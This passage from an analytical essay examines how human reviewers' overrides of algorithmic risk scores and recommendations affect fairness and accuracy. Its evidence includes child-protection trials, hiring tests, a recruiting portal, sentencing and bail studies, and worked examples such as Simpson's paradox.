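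Small groups are vulnerable for a similar reason when training data is tampered with. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) examines an adversary who can replace a fraction of the records a model learns from. The harm to fairness depends on that fraction and on how common each group is, and the problem is especially hard if one group is underrepresented. The adversary can even make the most accurate model very unfair. Reviewers are not adversaries with full knowledge of the learning method, so the result overstates the danger from them. But an office that trains its next model on past decisions will also train it on their overrides, and a shared mistake about a small group could then persist after those reviewers have left.

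### The experiments on housing data

The bound describes what could happen. Tschiatschek and colleagues also tried to measure what overrides do, using a dataset about house prices around Boston. They chose it because they wanted results that others could easily reproduce, and most public datasets on employment contain no information about individuals. The one exception they found, about the employability of students in the Philippines, lacked proper documentation.

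The housing data cover 506 census tracts, which are small areas used in the American census, with 13 features for each. The model has to predict whether a tract's median home value is in the upper or lower half. The authors treated two features as sensitive, a variable about the share of Black residents and the property tax rate. They then trained a logistic regression to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) \;-\; \sum_{l} w_l\,\rho_l, \qquad \rho_l = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_{l,i} - \bar{x}_l)\,d_i\right|$$

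The sum on the left rewards the model, with parameters $\theta$, for giving a high probability to the recorded label $y_i$ of each tract, based on its features $x_i$. The penalty $\rho_l$ measures how much the model's decisions $d_i$ depend on sensitive feature $l$. It is zero if the tracts that the model places in the upper half have the same average value of that feature as all tracts. The weights $w_l$ express how much the organisation cares about avoiding dependence on each feature. They are set at 0.5 for the race variable and 0.25 for the tax rate.

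The first experiment was a search for other weights that would have led to almost the same decisions. A wide range of weights changed the decisions in at most 1% of cases, or about five of the 506 tracts. Reviewers allowed to override 1% of decisions could therefore replace the results of the organisation's weights with those of quite different weights. The paper describes this as a transfer of power to reviewers. The result can also be read as reassuring, because a change in weights that alters only five decisions may not matter much. Which reading is better depends on whether the five tracts belong to one small group.

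They then simulated conscientious reviewers, who change randomly chosen recommendations to match the recorded label, and averaged the effects over 1,000 runs. The more corrections the reviewers made, the worse the fairness statistics became. This follows largely from the set-up, because the penalties had pushed the model away from the recorded labels to counter the existing inequalities they reflect, and each correction pushed a decision back. Something similar could happen in an employment office if reviewers correct recommendations according to who found work in the past, since employers' prejudices affected those outcomes too.

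The effect of a given number of corrections also varied a lot from run to run. An organisation that only counts overrides would miss this variation, just as it would miss the difference between 20 scattered changes and 20 changes to one group.

Their last experiment concerned reviewers who each see only part of the population. It split the tracts into two groups by the race variable and compared three strategies on data not used to train the models. Lower values are better for both fairness statistics, and the ± figures are standard errors.

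| Strategy | Race variable | Tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution for the whole population | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Reviewers correct some decisions to the recorded label | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Reviewers pursue the organisation's objective within their own part | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

The numbers are too uncertain to support the authors' claim that the single solution is the best trade-off and that local strategies can disturb it. If the errors are independent, the largest difference from the single solution (7.99 against 6.65) is about 1.7 times its standard error, and the others are smaller. Local reviewers who pursued the organisation's objective also did better than the single solution on the race variable and accuracy. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25, their total penalty would be 3.94, against 4.18 for the single solution.

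It is also hard to treat the single solution as a standard that local reviewers fail to meet, because it was right 45% of the time. A coin toss would be right about half the time, since the label divides the tracts at the median.

The race variable makes the comparison even harder to interpret. It is calculated as $1000(b - 0.63)^2$, where $b$ is the share of a town's residents who are Black, so a town where 26% of residents are Black and one where all of them are both get 136.9. The economists who built the dataset in the 1970s to study air pollution assumed that home values fall as a town's Black share rises, then recover at very high shares. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, a guide from an open-source project on fairness in machine learning, points out that they gave no evidence for this curve or its 63% turning point. Fairlearn strongly discourages using the data for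 predictive modelling. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular software library, do the same in *sklearn.datasets.load boston*, except for code that studies or teaches about the ethical problem.

The dividing line between the paper's two subpopulations is a value of 50. If this cutoff was applied to the variable in its original form, only 20 of the 506 tracts in the copy hosted by TU Berlin (2005) fall below it, and all 20 have home values in the lower half. A model trained separately on those tracts would have no training examples from the upper half, and the test data would include only about four of the 20 tracts.

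In these experiments, formulas and random draws stood in for the reviewers, and the cases were areas of a city rather than clients. The simulations covered a single round of decisions, although the organisation's aim in the theory is to change society over time. They illustrate how overrides can affect group statistics, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in an employment office.

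### Two fair offices with an unequal total

The argument about local reviewers is much stronger than the experiment. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that the whole population is a mixture of the populations that reviewers see. If each reviewer finds the best solution for their own part, these solutions may not add up to the best one for everybody, as simple arithmetic can show.

Suppose an agency has two offices with 100 clients each. Office 1 has 80 men and 20 women and approves 50% of each group. Office 2 has 20 men and 80 women and approves 20% of each group.

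| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Office 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both offices | 44 of 100 (44%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Neither office treats men and women differently, yet men's overall approval rate is 18 percentage points higher. Overrides could have caused the whole gap. If the algorithm had recommended approval for 20% of men and 20% of women in both offices, there would have been no gap before review. Reviewers in office 1 then approve a further 30% of each group (24 men and 6 women), so an auditor who checked that office for sex discrimination would find none.

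The overall gap is

$$G = \sum_k r_k\,(m_k - f_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the approval rate in office $k$, $m_k$ is the share of all men who go to that office and $f_k$ is the share of all women who do. Here it is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.18. The gap disappears if both offices have the same approval rate or if men and women are spread over the offices in the same way. Most agencies cannot count on either of these, because offices serve different districts and have different budgets.

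Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The best-known example, which *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) retells, comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, it accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments the paper shows, but the overall rate was higher for men because men and women tended to apply to different departments.

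Researchers have proved general versions of this for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that neither fairness at every site nor fairness overall implies the other. For suitable measures, the unfairness at the sites and the differences between their populations together set an upper limit on the overall unfairness. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) adds that an overall disparity can remain even if each site uses the best possible local correction. An organisation that wants both kinds of fairness must therefore require both. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) does this by giving each its own constraint and tolerance.

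A reviewer who learns about the 18-point gap might try to close it alone. To do this without changing the total number of approvals, office 1 would have to move nine places from men to women. It would then approve 19 of its 20 women (95%) and 31 of its 80 men (39%), which is plainly unfair to that office's men. If office 2 also tried to close the gap and gave its four men's places to women, the agency would approve 39% of women and 31% of men. The offices would have created an 8-point gap in favour of women because neither knew what the other was doing.

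The agency could instead have both offices approve 35% of their clients. That keeps the total at 70 approvals, gives men and women the same overall rate and treats them equally within each office. But it means moving 15 approvals from office 1 to office 2, which no reviewer in either office has the authority to do. If office 1 approves more people because there are more jobs nearby, the move would also leave fewer people in work.

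## What happened when staff overrode algorithms in practice

Much of the evidence on real overrides comes from child protection. Agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. They cannot visit every family, so staff have to decide, often within minutes, whether to investigate or close the report. Some agencies give them a risk score for each child, calculated from the family's records. Researchers have compared these scores with staff decisions and sometimes with what later happened to the children.

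The software usually gives a score without recommending a decision, so an override in these agencies means closing a high-scoring report or investigating a low-scoring one.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They describe it in *Better Together?*, a different paper from the study of the Austrian algorithm with the same title. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of social workers decided whether to investigate, and for a random selection of households they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The probability was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and left out the new allegation, which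 the teams heard in full. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The agency's goal was to protect children with its existing investigators, who could handle about 30% of reports. Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of injuries, emergency admissions and other possible signs of abuse or neglect, based on hospital records from the whole state. When teams had access to the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell 21%, from 0.166 per child to about 0.13, although this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Teams investigated the same share of reports with or without the score.

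Teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated high-scoring children about as often as teams without access, but they seem to have become better at choosing which high-scoring reports to close. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score and 0.1 above when they could, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the current allegation. The teams' notes give this some support, since teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior".

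Closing a report with a score of 20 can be right even if the score is accurate. The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care, but an investigation is worthwhile only if it is likely to change something for the child. In this county, the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no record and therefore a low score. A family with a long record may have a high score, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

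The score and the staff appear to have reduced different disparities. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score. With it, the rates were about the same. But if the agency had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than staff did on their own.

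The result for Black children is fragile, because the sample included only 170 of them and some comparison groups had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills also corrected an earlier claim about disparities in children's health, after finding that a software error had produced the highly significant reduction reported in previous drafts. In the February 2026 version, the estimated reductions are still large, at 50% to 80%, but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

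The trial compared teams that had a score with teams that did not, so it did not directly test whether teams should have followed the score more closely. The law did not allow a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could have been due to chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that a score helps staff than that staff make better decisions than the algorithm would alone.

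### Caseworkers' reasons for disregarding a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined what teams thought about a score, which hospital records cannot show. It used transcripts of caseworkers' meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Only randomly selected teams had access to the score, and they looked at it after their first discussion of the report.

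Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought mid-range scores were useless. This is understandable, because the team had to choose between two options and a middling score didn't support either one. The screen also showed the probability of foster care at each score. The county or the teams could have used these probabilities to set a cut-off, but the researchers never heard caseworkers reason this way.

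Caseworkers accepted a score when it agreed with the team's view and usually looked for a fault in it when it disagreed. They said it gave too much weight to old records or to a parent's drinking, or that it missed context. For example, they defended four decisions to close a report by pointing out that the family was already in touch with social workers or that a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

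A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that the child's cuts might not be from scratching, and the team reconsidered. In the other, the child already had an open case, but the team alerted the colleagues responsible for it because the score was 20. Overall, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

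Many of the caseworkers' reasons for disagreeing with the tool were good, because it had no access to the new report. But they did not question scores that matched their own judgement, even though those scores had the same limitations. Some also misunderstood the tool, for example by expecting a parent's criminal record to raise the score when the tool did not use such records. The transcripts don't show how often the caseworkers were right, because the researchers did not follow the families afterwards. Only one county took part, it had only just started using the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

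### Recruiters with a list of recommended candidates

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, the goal in question is equal treatment of men and women. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and typically contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. (Kaya works at Jobindex.) They measured gender fairness with the ratio

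$$R = \frac{P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{contacted} \mid \text{man})}$$

where the probabilities refer to everyone whose CV was available that month. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter, and a ratio of 0.8 means that a woman's chance was 80% of a man's.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, if the software had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
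| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the list produced the most equal results, although the list was the least equal. (The paper reports a difference of 0.063 between recruiters who checked the list and those who skipped it, but its averages differ by only 0.041.) Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together do better than either alone, and suggest that seeing the recommendations influences the later search.

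A simpler explanation for the high ratio in the later search is that recruiters had already picked more men than women from the list. If 20 men and 20 women are suitable for a vacancy and the recruiter picks 6 men and 4 women, 14 men and 16 women remain, so a search that ignored gender would now find more women than men. This would not explain why the whole shortlist was more equal, but the choice of vacancies might. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the list, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed. A search for an electrician lowers the ratio because most electricians are men, and recruiters may have skipped the list more often for such jobs.

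It is also unclear whether the recruiters were trying to help women. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, and stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021. The software learned from candidates' responses to recruiters, and Kaya and Bogers suspect it picked up biases from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, recruiters may have unknowingly corrected a bias that came partly from their own earlier decisions.

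More equal shortlists did not seem to reduce the quality of the matches. Vacancies with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates (a correlation of 0.067). But a positive reply does not mean the candidate was hired, and Jobindex does not learn whom the employer hires.

### Earlier results from Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a child protection score in August 2016. Because of a software fault, the system sometimes read entries in a family's records as zero and showed staff a wrong score. This created a natural experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the model should have produced, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

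Staff often reacted as if they knew the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Reports scored as highest-risk carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close them. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. They were less successful when a score was too high but below the top of the scale, and treated these reports much like correctly scored ones.

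Staff could do this because they had information from the phone call and could look up the original records, where the missing entries were still visible. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, an advantage that may be lost as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, reports that less experienced staff follow the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without a tool.

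A second group of researchers compared racial disparities in the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those in the decisions the tool would have made alone (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). They repeated the analysis after the county sent them better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

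This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the tool's figures assume that the county would investigate every child with a high-risk label, or about 59% of Black and white children. Staff investigated about 47%. If the county had investigated only the 27% with the "mandatory" label, the gap would have been 11.7 points. A rough interpolation gives the tool a gap of about 15 or 16 points at the staff's 47% rate, still about twice the staff's gap.

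The racial gap in actual investigations barely changed from the 7.8 points recorded before the tool arrived. Staff prevented an increase that would have followed if the county had let the tool decide. It is less clear whether they intended to. In a post about the study, the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term from ten years ago was irrelevant. If such records are more common among Black families, discounting them narrows the gap whatever the worker's motive.

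The effect of these overrides on accuracy depends on the dataset. In the first, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%, which suggests that overrides reduced accuracy. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate. They also object to the standard, because it rates staff on outcomes that the tool was built to predict but staff were not trying to predict. The decision also influences the outcome, since an investigation can lead to a foster placement.

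### Outcomes known only for the people selected

Overrides are hard to judge by their results because an organisation often sees results only for the people it selected. For example, an employer knows how long its employees stay but not how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

Suppose a firm hires 60 people. A test recommended 50 of them, who stay for 12 months on average. The manager hired the other ten against the test's advice, and they stay for 9 months. The overrides look like mistakes, but the manager also turned down ten recommended applicants to make room. The effect of the overrides on total time in the job is

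$$\Delta = k\,(\bar{Y}_{\text{in}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{out}})$$

where $k$ is the number of overrides, $\bar{Y}_{\text{in}}$ is the average stay of the people the manager hired instead, and $\bar{Y}_{\text{out}}$ is the average stay that the rejected applicants would have had. If the manager noticed that those ten disliked shift work and they would have left after 6 months, the overrides gained 10 × (9 − 6) = 30 months. If they would have stayed for 12 months like the others, the overrides lost 30 months. The firm's records are identical in both cases, because they do not contain $\bar{Y}_{\text{out}}$.

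In *Discretion in Hiring*, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the best, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Employees hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 15% longer. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, and compared managers who had similar applicants but made different numbers of exceptions. Employees hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. If the exceptions had reflected good information that the test lacked, those employees should have stayed at least as long as the others.

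This method avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it compares everyone a manager hired, rather than comparing the exceptions with the other hires. It does not completely rule out other explanations. For example, managers who make many exceptions might also be worse at running a team, and their staff might leave for that reason. However, green applicants whom a manager first passed over and hired later tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired before them.

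Child protection has a similar problem. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues checked some of the overrides against the agency's next decision, whether to open a case after its visit. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. This suggests staff were right to investigate the reports whose scores were too low. But nobody visited the families whose reports staff closed, so the records contain no information about the dangers staff missed.

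Hospital records solve part of this problem, because a child can go to hospital whether or not the agency investigated. But an investigation may prevent the harm that would have proved it necessary. Grimon and Mills therefore looked at the children whose reports teams initially closed without investigating. These children's later injuries give some indication of how much danger the teams had overlooked. Because the trial assigned households at random, the children in both groups were equally at risk to begin with. The harm index for closed reports was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, which suggests that those teams left fewer endangered children without an investigation, although the result is only significant at the 10% level.

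### Young defendants in Virginia

Hoffman and colleagues could treat a short stay as a bad result because the firms wanted employees to stay. What counts as a bad result is less obvious in a criminal court. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied how judges used Virginia's risk score for diverting low-risk offenders from prison, the same score on which Ge and colleagues based their simulation.

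In response to the risk score, judges gave defendants with high scores longer sentences than before and those with low scores shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were systematically lenient to young defendants. Being young raised a defendant's score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less culpable. If judges had followed the score completely, many more young people would have gone to prison.

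The judges may have agreed that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought that he deserved a shorter sentence. In a study that measured only reoffending, this leniency would count as a series of errors.

Not every pattern in the judges' overrides has such a defence. Some judges in Ge and colleagues' data were more likely to accept a lenient recommendation if the defendant was white. Judges can justify leniency towards the young in open court, but no judge could justify this. (De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar finding about bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants.)

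### Mistakes and unmeasured goals

An override that worsens a measured result is a mistake if the reviewer was pursuing the measured goal and misjudged the case. It can be defensible if the reviewer had another goal that the law or the organisation accepts, as the Virginia judges did when they were lenient towards the young. The managers' exceptions look more like mistakes, because the firms wanted employees to stay longer and the exceptions made that less likely.

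The managers might have had other aims, such as finding productive people or giving someone a chance. Hoffman and colleagues checked output data and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in return for the shorter stays. Neither output nor length of stay would reveal a preference for applicants who deserved a chance. But each exception left a green applicant without the job, at least for a time, and that person may have deserved a chance too.

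Some overrides that appear to serve a different goal are disagreements about how to measure the same one. Caseworkers in Douglas County closed a report because a social worker was already helping the family. They were still trying to protect children, but they disagreed with the score because it measured the child's risk rather than the benefit of another investigation. The remedy in such cases is a better measure, such as the hospital records used in the Colorado trial. A team that closes a report with a score of 20 seems to have ignored an obvious warning if the measure is foster care risk. But hospital records showed that the children in such reports did only slightly worse than average when the team had seen the score.

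Differences in information probably explain much of the remaining contrast between the managers and the child protection staff. The staff in Allegheny County had the original records and a description of what had just happened to the child, both of which bear directly on whether to investigate. A manager who interviews an applicant also learns things that the test does not measure, but a good impression in an interview may be of little use in predicting whether the applicant will still be in the job a year later. Extra information improves decisions only if it helps to predict an outcome that matters, and people may not notice when it doesn't.

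A reviewer can claim that almost any override serves an unmeasured goal, so an organisation needs a way to test such claims. It can start by asking whether the reviewer's reason implies a factual prediction. Suppose a manager hires a yellow applicant because she was ill on the day of the test, which implies that the test underestimated her. If she leaves after two months, that proves little, because people leave jobs for many reasons. But if he makes 50 exceptions for applicants who were ill, and they leave as early as other yellow applicants, then illness was probably not the cause of their low scores, even though the reason sounded fair in each case.

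A judge who gives a young defendant a shorter sentence because his youth makes him less culpable makes no such prediction. A high reoffending rate among young defendants would not refute her reason, however many cases the state counted. Legislators could learn from the rate how much crime this leniency leads to, and then decide whether they still want judges to treat youth as a reason for it.

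## Why reviewers side with the employer or protect themselves

A reviewer who thinks a recommendation is wrong may follow it anyway. Some reviewers do this out of loyalty, because they think the employer is entitled to decide what matters. Others are protecting themselves, because an override that turns out badly could damage their reputation or get them fired. These motives often lead to the same decision but call for different remedies. A loyal reviewer will decide differently once the organisation explains its goals better, while a frightened one needs to know who will be blamed if an override turns out badly.

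### An experiment with recruiters and bank staff

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that stood in for a job. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much of the proceeds to pay back.

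In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources (HR) and banking chose between these applicants. Each saw 12 pairs and picked one applicant from each, knowing only the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The HR staff's pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right, and the bankers' pay depended on how much one of theirs had repaid.

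A group of 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had a "fair" model, and 477 had a "generic" one. The generic models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair models left out those two features, which made them only modestly fair, since income or education can still partly indicate gender or nationality. The researchers had tried to correct both biases with a specialised toolkit, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once. They told the professionals who had a model which kind it was, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

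The professionals made little use of either model. Even when the model graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but because they followed it so rarely, they earned no more than the group without a model. They were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, so the warning seems to have made no difference.

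The models still changed who got chosen. Professionals without a model favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against both women and Italians.

People can mostly disregard a model and still reverse their treatment of men and women. Suppose, with invented numbers, that professionals choose the woman in 52 out of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If the model changes only five of these choices, always in favour of the man, they choose the woman in 47. This can happen because the generic model pushes in the same direction every time, whereas the professionals' own preferences differ and partly cancel out.

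The professionals also tended to choose the types of applicant they had said they preferred before the task. Gaudeul and colleagues had wondered whether a fair model would give prejudiced people a neutral baseline and so help them discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this, since stated preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups. They conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. But people who hardly use a model will choose as they would have without it, so these overrides need not have been a reaction to its fairness.

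The experiment does not show that the professionals put money before fairness. Their pay rewarded them for picking productive workers and reliable borrowers, much as a firm's commercial interest would, and nobody lost anything by discriminating. The generic models were also more accurate on the applicants' data, at about 91% to 92% against 84.5% for the fair models. A professional who knew this and cared only about pay would have followed the generic model more readily than the fair one, but on average the professionals did not.

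### Thirteen volunteers on their employers

The evidence about loyalty comes from follow-up interviews (one hour) and group sessions (two hours) with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society, but they saw their role as representing the employer's point of view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

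In its summary of EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission says that professionals often put company interests first, but does not mention that this finding rests on thirteen volunteers, less than 1% of the participants. They described their attitudes in a conversation, which is weaker evidence than a record of their decisions at work. But people who talk to researchers about discrimination have good reason to sound fairer than they are, so the volunteers seem unlikely to have exaggerated their willingness to put the company first.

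This loyalty can be useful. In the example of the course with 100 places, the office wanted equal admission rates, and a reviewer who set aside her own view of who deserved a place would have helped it achieve them. An employer that cares about equal treatment needs staff who will put its policy above their own sense of fairness, but such staff will be just as loyal to an employer that doesn't care about equal treatment.

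The volunteers may also have deferred because they had little else to guide them. They wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. They thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than software could, especially the "soft" qualities that come across in an interview. But a reviewer who never learns whether her judgement was right will find it hard to defend it against a company guideline.

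### The private cost of an error

A reviewer who is protecting herself can reach a different decision from a loyal colleague even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose a child protection worker has to decide whether to investigate a report, and the child will come to harm with probability $p$ if nobody does. Assume for simplicity that an investigation always prevents the harm. If a needless investigation costs 1 unit and a missed harm costs $r$ units, she should investigate when

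$$p\,r > (1-p)\times 1, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the expected harm from closing the report, and the right side is the expected harm from investigating a family needlessly. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, she should investigate when the risk is above 5%.

Now suppose she expects an inquiry, hostile newspapers and perhaps dismissal if a child in a closed case dies, but no consequences if an investigation finds nothing. If this makes a missed harm count 99 times as much to her as a needless investigation, she will investigate when the risk is above 1%, even though her estimate of the risk has not changed.

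The difference is large if many reports fall between the two thresholds. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports:

| Risk of harm | Reports | Children harmed if nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 500 | 2 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |

The agency investigates 200 reports with a threshold of 5% and 500 with a threshold of 1%. The extra 300 investigations protect nine children and put 291 families through a needless investigation. If a missed harm counts 19 times as much as a needless investigation, the extra investigations prevent 9 × 19 = 171 units of harm and cause 291, so the agency is 120 units worse off. The frightened worker counts a missed harm 99 times as much, so for them the extra investigations prevent 9 × 99 = 891 units of harm, far more than the 291 they cause.

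Some people will side with the worker because of the nine children. They may be right, but then they disagree with the ratio of 19 and can argue publicly for a higher one. The worker based her ratio of 99 on what might happen to her, and she is unlikely to put that reason in the file.

Few agencies have enough investigators to look into half of all reports. If this agency can investigate only 200, and the worker would be blamed equally for any missed harm, she will still choose the 200 riskiest reports. Fear affects which reports she chooses if she would be blamed more for some missed harms than for others, and a recommendation on file can create that difference.

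Suppose 80 of her 99 units are blame. If the software recommended closing a report, she can point to that afterwards, and the blame might fall to 30 units. Her total loss from a missed harm is then 49 units, so she investigates if the risk is above 2%. If the software labelled the report high-risk and she closed it, the blame might rise to 180 units, so she investigates if the risk is above 0.5%. She can therefore judge the risks to two children correctly and still investigate the safer one. She will investigate a report labelled high-risk even if the phone call convinces her that the risk is only 0.7%, and close a report with a risk of 1.5% if the software recommended closing it.

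### Bail judges in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this kind of effect in about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to get out of jail. The employee could mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which was based on a points score for how likely the defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date.

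A law that took effect in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money from anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could reject it with a reason as short as "flight risk". Risk levels were still calculated the same way, so a judge who already used them learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

Albright uses this to distinguish between two theories of how recommendations affect judges. In both, judges face criticism if someone they release without money bail then commits a crime or misses court. They face less criticism for being too strict, because nobody can show that someone kept in jail would have behaved well outside. If a recommendation only improves judges' predictions, the new law should have changed nothing. If it also reduces the blame for a mistake, judges should have become more lenient towards defendants at low and moderate risk, but not towards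 those at high risk.

The results fit the second theory. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Part of this rise may have occurred because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk levels, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the remaining cases, and looking only at defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, Albright attributes a rise of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation itself. Of the defendants just above the cut-off, 16% received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

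A further check used defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors. Judges can easily recognise such defendants as low-risk without software, yet lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright suggests that the legislature protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that the decision had followed the state's recommendation. Judges in New York, for example, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. By contrast, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

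The court records contain nothing about blame, so Albright could not test this explanation directly. (The abstract on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis website refers more generally to recommendations changing the downsides of certain decisions.) Judges also learned from the recommendation what the legislature wanted. A judge who became more lenient for that reason would be acting out of loyalty, but her decisions would look the same in the data as those of a judge avoiding blame.

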